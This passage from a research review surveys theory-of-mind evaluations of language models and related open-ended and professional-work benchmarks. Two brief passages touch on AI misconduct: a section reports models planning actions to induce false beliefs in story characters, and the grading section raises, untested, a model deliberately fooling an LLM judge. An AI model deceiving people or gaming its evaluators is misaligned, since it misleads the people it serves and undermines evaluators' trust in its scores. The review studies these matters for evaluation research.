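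The expected answer is the suitcase. In the usual version, the flower goes into the chest and then into the suitcase, so Adu can't see it when he returns and still wrongly believes it is in the chest. Here it lies on top of the suitcase, and he will see it as soon as he looks around. Claude listed the moves correctly, wrote that this was a classic false-belief task, and answered "the chest". Its summary included nothing about what Adu would see when he came in.

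De Haan and colleagues think this alteration is less trivial than it looks, because people solve it by picturing the room. They may be right, but the wording is also misleading, because the story ends by stressing that Adu doesn't know what happened, and a person who can already see a flower doesn't normally "look for" it. A reader could think the question is about the moment before he sees the suitcase. Nobody tested these new stories on people, and after the results with 757 participants, it would be unwise to assume that everyone would say "the suitcase".

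### More robust, or better practised?

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less easily misled by odd wording but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. Their evidence is that Claude scored 100% on five of the altered stories with reasoning and 70% without it. When Claude without reasoning claimed that Jake would believe a false label he had written himself, asking "Why?" was enough for it to correct the mistake, so it evidently could solve the problem.

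The conclusion is plausible but rests on only ten questions about five stories. The comparison also can't show what reinforcement learning added, because Claude with its reasoning switched off has still had that training. De Haan and colleagues rely on the pass@k research on mathematics for evidence of what the training added, and suggest a similar experiment on theory of mind. If a base model solved the flower story in even a few of several hundred attempts, that would support their view.

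Models may also have memorised the Sally-Anne test. Two of the three stories at each level were modified, but all three had the same structure, and models sometimes said they were looking at a false-belief test. De Haan and colleagues argue that recognising the test can't explain the progress on so many other kinds of story. It could still explain failures such as the one involving the flower. That explanation fits some results on the ParaphrasedToMi benchmark, which De Haan and colleagues reprint from a 2025 study by Kim and others. The benchmark includes stories in which the character's belief is false and others in which it is true.

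| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones, so its average didn't change. It seems to have treated more characters as mistaken. A test of only false beliefs would have shown a large improvement. The larger o1 didn't follow this pattern, and its average rose with effort.

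The same study reran FANToM with newer models. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview, were much more consistent than GPT-4o, completing 38% and 44% of the sets compared with its 11%. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, completed only 2%, even at high reasoning effort.

### When longer reasoning doesn't help

Gong and colleagues compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three benchmarks. HiToM has the nested beliefs, ToMATO has conversations between characters, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state, including desires, emotions and intentions. Three of the comparisons look like this:

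| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 54.9% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 68.0% | 71.4% | 77.5% |

The reasoning models scored higher in every comparison on ToMBench but lower in every comparison on ToMATO, mostly by a few points. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. Cutting off a model's reasoning early, or after it had written "wait" too often, generally improved its HiToM score. Gong and colleagues suggest that doubts accumulate in a long chain of thought about beliefs because, unlike a long calculation, it has no intermediate results to check.

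A simpler explanation may be that DeepSeek R1 got many HiToM questions wrong because it reached the output limit before finishing. The researchers limited each output to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) wherever they could adjust the setting. That is roughly 8,000 characters in English, and the model's wrong answers cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. If the limit caused these errors, the benefit of stopping early would come from making the model give an answer at all. Hard questions also tend to produce both long responses and mistakes, whatever the limit.

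Other studies found that longer reasoning made little difference. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adapted a test in which people who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that an ignorant character will look there. GPT-5 gave the correct container a probability of about 100% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so more reasoning could not improve its answers. GPT-4o's answers were erratic. On Yang and colleagues' harder stories, GPT-5 scored 57% at low effort and 58% at both medium and high.

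### Tests that models can't have memorised

Yang and colleagues shortened 500 amateur stories and gave each a fact the main character couldn't know. In one, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. Deeper in the brush, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The question is whether Mark will next look for Rufus or call an ambulance.

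He will look for Rufus, because he doesn't know about the injured person. The question doesn't mention knowledge or belief, and nobody in the story has an outdated belief that would give the model a familiar pattern to follow. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 69%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro (67%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (66%) and GPT-5.4 (61%). GPT-4o scored 49%, no better than guessing. People scored 92%, but only two took the test, answering 50 questions each.

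When the prompt told models to focus on what the character knew, accuracy rose by nearly 15 points on average, and the best score reached 85%. Many of the errors therefore came from models not thinking about the character's knowledge, rather than being unable to work it out. Replies in the ChangeMyView study likewise improved once the prompt described the poster's state of mind. But the story results show more clearly than that study could that models in early 2026 often didn't consider other minds without a reminder.

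One possible objection, from Hu and colleagues' review, is that putting a scene into words makes every detail seem relevant, because readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. If a story mentions a bleeding person, readers expect Mark to find them, and a model that has learned from millions of stories may be predicting the plot. The two human readers coped with this, but it may be part of the difficulty for models.

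Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced the story with a game. Two players, both language models, each have a profession and see the same four words in random order. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a baker and the other a chemist, and the words are "dough", "molecule", "mixture" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what:

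| What the players know | Best word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Mixture | It suits both of them |
| The baker knows the other is a chemist, but the chemist knows nothing about the baker | Molecule | The chemist has no reason to think of dough |
| Neither knows the other's profession | House | It doesn't depend on either profession |

In every version, both players know who has been told what. A memorised answer helps little, because the same words call for a different choice in each condition. Two players choosing at random would both pick the best word only 6% of the time.

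Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the best word almost every time in the first two conditions, but struggled in the third unless the prompt instructed it to think about the other player's identity and knowledge. Most other models scored only about 20% to 30% in the second condition, usually because the better-informed player failed to allow for the other's ignorance. In the third, most scored between 10% and 30% with the added instruction and almost always failed without it.

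The comparison is limited because the other 13 models were small or lightweight and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so the word lists may suit its associations. But that wouldn't explain why it did so much worse in the third condition. The pattern suggests that it is harder for models to ignore their own knowledge than to use someone else's.

### What a pass shows

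Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Suppose a person sees some behaviour $A$ and infers a mental state $M$, while a model infers $M'$ from the same behaviour:

$$M = f(A), \qquad M' = f'(A)$$

Whether a model's answers match people's ($M = M'$) is a separate question from whether it computes them the way people do ($f = f'$). Kosinski's results and those of Strachan and colleagues bear mainly on the first question, and Ullman's altered stories mainly on the second. A model can match people on ordinary stories while using a different method, and the difference shows when the two methods give different answers to an unusual story.

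Hu and colleagues compare this with a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. If it were put in front of a mirror with a red dot on its forehead, it would pass a well-known test of self-recognition, but the test may still be a good one for children. They use this example to answer Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that a test can measure theory of mind in people without measuring it in a machine that passes by other means.

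They prefer the second standard, partly because nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They also worry that companies train their models on published failures. A model could memorise the answer to the transparent bag test, like one more line of a multiplication table, and pass without understanding the next test any better.

The second standard is hard to apply, however, because psychologists don't agree on how people do it. On one account, people have a rough theory of how mental states cause actions and run it backwards, which Bayes' rule can express:

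$$P(M \mid A) \propto P(A \mid M)\,P(M)$$

On one account, people infer beliefs from actions by weighing probabilities. Suppose Sally would walk to the basket 90% of the time if she believed the marble was there, and 5% of the time if she believed it was in the box. If both beliefs were equally likely beforehand, seeing her walk to the basket raises the probability that she believes the marble is there to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. On other accounts, people imagine what they would do in Sally's place, or judge her mental state directly from visible cues. A model that failed to match one of these accounts might still match another.

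De Haan and colleagues take the opposite position, that acting as if one had a skill is equivalent to having it. Even on this view, failures on altered stories matter because they show that the behaviour is unreliable. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest borrowing a method from animal research, where scientists rule out simpler explanations one at a time and build a case from many experiments. They credit Kosinski with excluding some simple shortcuts but want further tests to rule out learned associations.

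Researchers can also look inside a model, which they can't easily do with a child. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small models during false-belief stories. The classifiers could identify both what the character believed and what was true. That doesn't show that the models used this distinction to answer, or that people represent it in the same way. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) suggests that beliefs and facts share an internal slot, and that the model separates them by how it routes information. The study found that beliefs about beliefs use that slot too.

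## Using inferences about other minds in conversation and action

A model that correctly states what someone believes may still ignore that belief when it predicts what the person will do or chooses its own next move. Researchers found this in several tests between 2024 and 2026. A specific reminder often fixes the problem, which suggests that models don't use all the inferences they can make about other people. In ordinary conversation, though, users have so far noticed little difference from methods for improving theory of mind.

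### One story, three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested models on 1,147 two-sentence stories about people who lack an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The test asks three questions about each story:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
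3. She pays. Was that reasonable?

The answers are no, pay and yes, because Mary can't see inside the sealed can. The story leaves out that she didn't notice the mould, so the model has to infer it. The other stories involve everyday situations such as second-hand goods with hidden flaws, locked phones and unwitnessed cheating. Language models wrote 3,600 candidates, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all accepted.

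| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Each question has two options, so guessing would score about 50%, far above GPT-4o's 15% on the last question. GPT-4o usually judged people as if they knew what the reader knows. The reasoning models mostly did better, but GPT-5 scored lower than o1-preview on both of the harder questions, despite coming out almost a year later. Raising o1's reasoning effort added only about one point to its score on each of these questions. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were much more consistent across the three levels. The newest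 model in the study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

The near-perfect scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because nobody in these stories knows the hidden fact and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model, scored 92% on this question and 22% on the next one. It seems more likely that it tended to answer "no" than that it understood well what Mary can see. Gu and colleagues left out characters who know the facts because a model can answer questions about them without considering their beliefs. But including a few such stories would have revealed the habit, much as true-belief stories revealed o3-mini's tendency to treat everyone as mistaken.

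The last question is also ambiguous, since "reasonable" could mean sensible given all the facts. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings, such as whether it was wrong of Mary to pay. Three leading 2024 models scored no higher than 30% with any of them, so the wording probably isn't the main cause of the low scores.

### Reminding the model

Reasoning step by step doesn't help if no step concerns what the other person knows. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o had to predict whether the neighbour would offer to help or keep away and call animal control. It reasoned that the neighbour's main concern would be safety, and chose animal control.

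Gu and colleagues tried several additions to the prompt. These are GPT-4o's scores.

| Addition to the prompt | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Consider everyone's mental state | 47.3% | 14.9% |
| Think step by step | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| The model's own answer about what the person knows | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% |
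| Both the model's own answer and the instruction about awareness | 93.5% | 94.7% |

Telling GPT-4o in general terms to consider mental states did not improve its answers, but telling it to think about awareness was enough for it to get most of them right. It could evidently work out what the neighbour knew and draw the right conclusion, but it usually didn't do so without being told to think about awareness. That instruction also reveals what the test is about, and outside a test, the person writing the prompt may not know that the answer depends on what a neighbour can see.

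Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, repeated the test with three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what people knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Reminding it of the person's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Briefly training it on a related question just before each test question brought it to 69.7%.

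They also put the related question and its answer in the prompt, so it was no longer zero-shot. Llama's accuracy rose to 66.0% at predicting behaviour but fell from 26.2% to 14.0% at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. The lack of examples therefore can't be the whole problem. GPT-oss-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, judged 3.1% of the behaviour correctly without help and 42.2% with examples from other kinds of situation.

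Saxena and colleagues warn that such improvements don't prove the model already had the necessary knowledge, because a worked example may supply some of it. The scores also depend on the procedure. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55% on the same kind of judgement in Gu and colleagues' study, twice its score in Saxena and colleagues' study. Saxena and colleagues counted the answer with the higher probability as the model's choice, which may explain some of the difference.

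### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they measure only what they call literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. They think researchers should test functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a particular partner. With people, a test of prediction usually covers both, since a person who expects a friend to be late will normally plan around it, but models act on their predictions less consistently.

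Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Against an opponent that always plays rock, a sensible player soon switches to paper and stays with it. The researchers measured how far each model fell short of the best possible play, which they call regret. Averaged over $T$ rounds, it is

$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^* - r_t\right)$$

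Here $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^*$ is the reward for the best response. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always answers rock with paper has a regret of 0. One who plays all three moves equally often wins, draws and loses equally often, for an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1.

The researchers also had each model predict the opponent's next move and calculated the regret it would have had by acting on those predictions.

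| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| A simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 70B almost always predicted the next move correctly and still played little better than at random.

The gap remained when the researchers told Llama-3 70B, a better player, what its opponent was about to do, and its regret was still 0.24. Regret fell to 0.15 when they stressed in the prompt that the model should maximise its reward, and to 0.10 when they also removed the table of rewards. Riemer and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of reasoning over a long prompt. That is plausible, but it weakens the connection with theory of mind, because a player who knows that rock is coming needs only the rules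 of the game to choose paper.

By contrast, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, predicted just 64% of its opponent's moves but had a regret of only 0.07, slightly better than the simple learning program. Good prediction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good play. The model did much worse, with a regret of 0.91, against a tit-for-tat opponent, which responds to the other player's moves.

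One objection is that playing all three moves equally often is the textbook strategy, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues reply that this strategy protects against the worst possible opponent but gives up easy wins against the actual one, and that assistants mostly deal with people who don't play optimally. Another objection is that a little training would fix the problem. The researchers agree that it would in these games, but point out that companies don't retrain a model for each user. They also accept that good predictions are enough in some cases where a person makes the final decision.

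All the models in these experiments were open, and most were fairly weak even at the time. GPT-4 had a similar problem in an earlier experiment by Akata and colleagues, which Riemer and colleagues cite. In a game where the two players do best by taking turns getting their preferred outcome, GPT-4 learned to alternate only when the prompt had it predict its partner's move first. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the difference between prediction and action a "knowing-doing gap".

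### Acting to change a belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turns the Sally-Anne story into a test of whether models can plan around characters' beliefs. For example, the model might have to make Sally believe the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. It can move objects and send characters from room to room but can't talk to them, so it has to control what Sally sees and when.

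The researchers set 120 goals, each in five settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. Some goals involved true beliefs and others false ones, and some involved beliefs about another character's beliefs. The researchers tested six models, as well as 40 people who had first passed two easy tasks. Each person did 15 tasks in a click-and-drag version.

GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the goals and was the only model to outperform the people. True beliefs were easier to induce than false ones, for both models and people. Slater and colleagues consider this encouraging because inducing false beliefs is more likely to involve deception.

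The researchers also made a question version of every task. The model read a story in which the same goal had already been reached, then answered questions about who believed what. It passed if all its answers were right. These are the results for the 440 tasks involving false beliefs.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
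| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but achieved only a third of the goals. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, though its success at one only weakly predicted its success at the other. It achieved 82% of the goals for which it had answered the questions correctly, and 73% of those for which it hadn't. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52% and 31%. Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may be better prepared for tasks that involve acting because developers increasingly train models as agents.

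The same model predicted people's behaviour correctly in only 64% of the SimpleToM stories, which look much easier. One likely reason is that Slater and colleagues' goals specify whose beliefs matter and what those beliefs should be, whereas in the Pringles story the model has to infer without being told that Mary's knowledge matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro likewise needed a reminder to consider its partner's knowledge in part of the word-matching game. Rocca and colleagues found that even with that reminder, weaker models' reasoning often contradicted the prompt's account of who knew what.

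Slater and colleagues' task is also simpler than most real situations. The characters go wherever the model sends them and have no plans of their own. The people in the study had little reason to try hard. Their results also varied less across settings than the leading models' results did. GPT-5's higher score therefore doesn't show that it would handle real colleagues or customers better than a person would.

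### Testing the improvements in conversation

In a conversation, nobody lists the beliefs that matter. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether methods designed to raise scores on story tests also make a model better to talk to. They applied four methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B:

- **Foresee and reflect:** a prompt that tells the model to infer the user's underlying goal and anticipate follow-up questions.
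- **Perspective-taking:** a prompt that tells the model to work out what the user knows and wants before it answers.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** further training on theory-of-mind stories, rewritten so that one of the characters is "I".
- **Reinforcement learning:** training that rewards correct answers about similar stories, which the researchers could apply only to Llama.

They first checked the methods on story tests, where most of the gains were small. On HiToM, GPT-4o's score rose from 49% to 51–52%, and Llama's from 34% to 37–39%. On ToMi, another set of stories about moved objects, perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores. The exception was reinforcement learning, which raised Llama's ToMi score from 61% to 81%. GPT-4o therefore had little improvement to carry over into conversation.

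The researchers next tried the models on tasks with a definite goal. In ChatBench, a simulated user talks with the model to answer exam questions on subjects such as mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The table compares the ChatBench scores with the overall scores for counselling conversations from the MentalChat16K dataset.

| Version | ChatBench, GPT-4o | ChatBench, Llama | Counselling, GPT-4o | Counselling, Llama |
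|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83.18 | 71.38 | 7.37 | 7.37 |
| Foresee and reflect | 83.43 | 70.98 | 7.58 | 7.39 |
| Perspective-taking | 82.63 | 69.85 | 7.58 | 7.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.31 | 69.62 | 7.40 | 7.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | | 70.81 | | 7.38 |

GPT-4o gained at most 0.25 points on ChatBench, and all four methods lowered Llama's overall score. None produced a statistically significant gain. The results were similar when simulated users asked for help writing code and editing documents. Nearly every method made the code worse. In editing, two methods helped GPT-4o slightly, while Llama did best without any of them.

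These tasks may leave little room for theory of mind to help. A physics question has one right answer, and if the model can't do the physics, a better idea of what the user is thinking won't help much. A simulated user may also state its goals more explicitly than a person would. Gong and colleagues suggest another explanation, that working towards a goal requires tracking what the user knows and intends, while the methods mainly help with emotions.

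The counselling results were better, at least for GPT-4o. Both prompts raised its overall score by a statistically significant 0.21 points, and perspective-taking raised its score for listening by 0.49. The foresee-and-reflect prompt also told the model to keep an engaging and supportive tone, which may have made its replies seem more empathetic even if it understood the user no better. The perspective-taking prompt had no such instruction, so its gain is better evidence of improved understanding. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on stories both significantly lowered Llama's scores for ethical conduct, in these conversations and in a second set about emotional support.

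Finally, 100 people each discussed a problem of their choice, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, with several versions of one of the two models. In each of three rounds, they ranked the replies without knowing which version had written them, and the conversation continued from their favourite. Among the GPT-4o versions, foresee and reflect ranked first 29% of the time and the unchanged model 22%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama, so there was no sign of a shared preference among participants.

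The Llama version with reinforcement learning had gained 20 points on ToMi, but it came first only 11% of the time, when chance would give 20%. A model can evidently improve a lot on a story test without making users happier with its replies.

With about 50 people for each model, the study could have missed a small preference, and people with different problems may want different things from a reply. Participants judged only emotional conversations, not coding or tutoring. Both models date from 2024. A newer model might make better use of the prompts, or it might already do what they describe without being prompted.

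### The labels in the 2024 prompt

These experiments help to explain why the replies in the 2024 ChangeMyView study improved when the prompt included the poster's intention and emotion. In SimpleToM, a version of GPT-4 nearly always correctly identified what people were aware of but predicted their behaviour correctly only 63% of the time. Including its answer about awareness in the prompt raised this to 90%. If something similar happened on ChangeMyView, the zero-shot replies were weak partly because GPT-4 could infer the poster's emotion but didn't use that inference.

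SimpleToM's reminder contained the one fact that settled the question and was almost always correct, whereas the ChangeMyView labels were less reliable, especially those for intention. Even a useless label could have helped by drawing attention to the poster, but in SimpleToM a general instruction to consider mental states made no difference to GPT-4o. Any real benefit is therefore more likely to have come from the emotion labels than from the intention labels. Lenient marking in the second round could also explain the apparent benefit.

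Gong and colleagues' perspective-taking prompt comes close to a comparison that the 2024 study lacked, because it told the model to consider the user's state of mind without describing it. The prompt slightly improved GPT-4o's counselling scores, but the people in the conversations had no clear preference for it. GPT-4's approval rate on ChangeMyView rose among computer science students, but the posters themselves might likewise have noticed no difference. To find out, researchers could show consenting posters two replies, one written with the labels and one without, and ask which is more persuasive.

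## Open-ended questions that are not about other minds

A good reply to a ChangeMyView post can take many forms, but the model has to generate it without a list of options and probably has to understand the poster. A model that replies badly could be struggling with any of these. Exam questions, office work and requests for a metaphor help to separate them because they require little or no thought about anyone's beliefs. Models have trouble with these tasks too. They are less accurate without answer choices, they fall short of professionals at work that calls for judgement, and different models tend to give similar responses. Some of the weakness on ChangeMyView may therefore have nothing to do with theory of mind.

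### Exam questions without the options

Removing the options from a multiple-choice question changes the task but not the subject or the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* with two exams that developers often use to compare models. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects and has ten options per question.

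Some multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of these is a mammal?"), and others have several good answers. The researchers kept only the questions that two annotators both judged to be specific enough and to have a single right answer, which left 126 from GPQA-Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. Without the options, accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond questions dropped by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models would probably score higher.

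Guessing explains part of the drop. Suppose a model can produce the right answer to a share $p$ of the questions and picks the correct option with probability $g$ on the rest. Its multiple-choice score is

$$s = p + (1 - p)\,g$$

A model that can answer 60% of the questions unaided will score 70% if it guesses at random among four options on the rest. If it can always rule out two wrong options first, it will score 80%.

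The same formula shows how rankings can change. A second model might answer only 50% of the questions without options but rule out two wrong options on each of the others. It would score 75% with options, ahead of a model that could answer 60% and guessed blindly on the rest. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while some open models, such as WizardLM 2, fell sharply. The researchers find this plausible because companies usually optimise their commercial models for chat, where users don't supply options.

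Ruling out options doesn't always take knowledge of the subject. Suppose a question asks which planet has the shortest day and offers Jupiter, Sirius, the Moon and Halley's Comet. Anyone who knows that only Jupiter is a planet can answer it. They could even guess the answer without seeing the question, because Jupiter is the odd one out among a star, a moon and a comet.

Chandak and colleagues tested how much the options alone reveal about the answer by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

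| Test | Guessing | Trained model that saw only the options |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro is an extended version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. These options were meant to make the test harder, but they also made the right answers easier to spot. Models may not normally exploit such clues. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may ignore the clues altogether.

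These questions aren't fully open-ended, since each still has one right answer. Removing the options removed that answer from the input, so the drop, like the poor results on SimpleQA, shows that models are worse at producing an answer than at recognising one. It doesn't show whether having many good answers makes a task harder. But a model also has to produce a ChangeMyView reply from scratch, so it could do worse there than on a multiple-choice test of beliefs even if it understood people equally well in both.

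### Grading with and without the right answer

Chandak and colleagues also compared ways of grading answers that models write themselves. For one comparison they used the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics questions whose answers a program can check reliably. They measured how well each method agreed with the program using Scott's π, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa.

| How the researchers scored Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with the program |
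|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compared its answer with the right one | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compared its answer with the right one | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judged its answer without the right one | 0.72 |
| It had to accept or reject each option separately | 0.43 |
| It took an ordinary multiple-choice test | 0.26 |

A tiny grader that had the right answer did much better than a grader about 400 times its size that didn't. The fourth method put Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50%, almost the same as the 52% from comparing answers, but it often disagreed with the program about which questions the model had got right, so similar averages can hide disagreements about individual questions.

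Programs can't check most answers to GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so people graded those. Recent models that were given the right answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Models that judged without it did worse, and more than 80% of the mistakes DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made without it consisted of accepting wrong answers. Such leniency inflates scores much as guessing does. If 60 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all of those plus a quarter of the others, the reported score will be 70%.

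Judges have other known biases. Labruna and colleagues found that models comparing two ChangeMyView replies tended to pick the second, and Gunjal and colleagues warned that preference models reward length and formatting. Judges can also favour their own writing. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of this when the judge had the right answer, but they didn't test whether a model could deliberately fool the judge, for instance by giving several answers at once.

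An open-ended question has no right answer to give the judge. Chandak and colleagues accept that their method doesn't suit tasks such as translation and summarisation, and suggest rubrics instead. The judge that scored 0.72 is more like a judge of ChangeMyView replies, but that figure may still be too optimistic for those replies, because a judge can often check a mathematical answer by solving the problem again.

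### Work that professionals assess

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from the ordinary work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks span 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. *GDPval* found that the best models of 2025 were approaching industry experts in the quality of the finished work, and that performance had improved roughly linearly over time.

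Models also did better when the task came with more context, which fits Brown and colleagues' point that a vaguely worded request can be unfairly hard. An experienced accountant knows what a client's quarterly report normally includes, but a model may have to guess unless the prompt explains it.

A benchmark like this depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in November 2026, although it did badly at software engineering. The ranking only compares models with each other, so it doesn't show that any of them can match a lawyer or a chip designer.

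Rubrics are another way to assess professional work, and HealthBench uses them for medical conversations. The research group Epoch AI took a similar approach to its own staff's work, giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held their work to the standard it expects of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

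Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks. Again, none met the standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

A score of 65% can describe work that is nearly finished or work that nobody can use. Suppose a draft article meets 13 of the 20 criteria in a rubric. If the other seven concern the captions and the length, an editor can fix it in an hour. If one of them requires the main figure to be correct, the editor may have to redo the analysis. The average score could therefore rise for quite a while before Epoch could hand over any of the jobs to a model. Eleven tasks from one organisation are also a small sample, and they aren't completely free of other minds, because drafting an article requires thinking about its readers to some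 extent.

### Tasks that are hard to score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has tested models on both checkable and less checkable work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents evidence on how well public models do work relevant to AI research.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

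METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must be fairly low, since a model can reach it without producing any useful designs.

Scoring philosophical arguments is the closest of these tasks to ChangeMyView. The grader must judge how well an argument supports its conclusion, without an answer key, but doesn't need to know anything about the person who wrote it. The result suggests that models are worse than people at weighing arguments even when nobody's state of mind matters. They may not be worse at writing arguments, since models on ChangeMyView have won many deltas with their replies but predicted deltas poorly.

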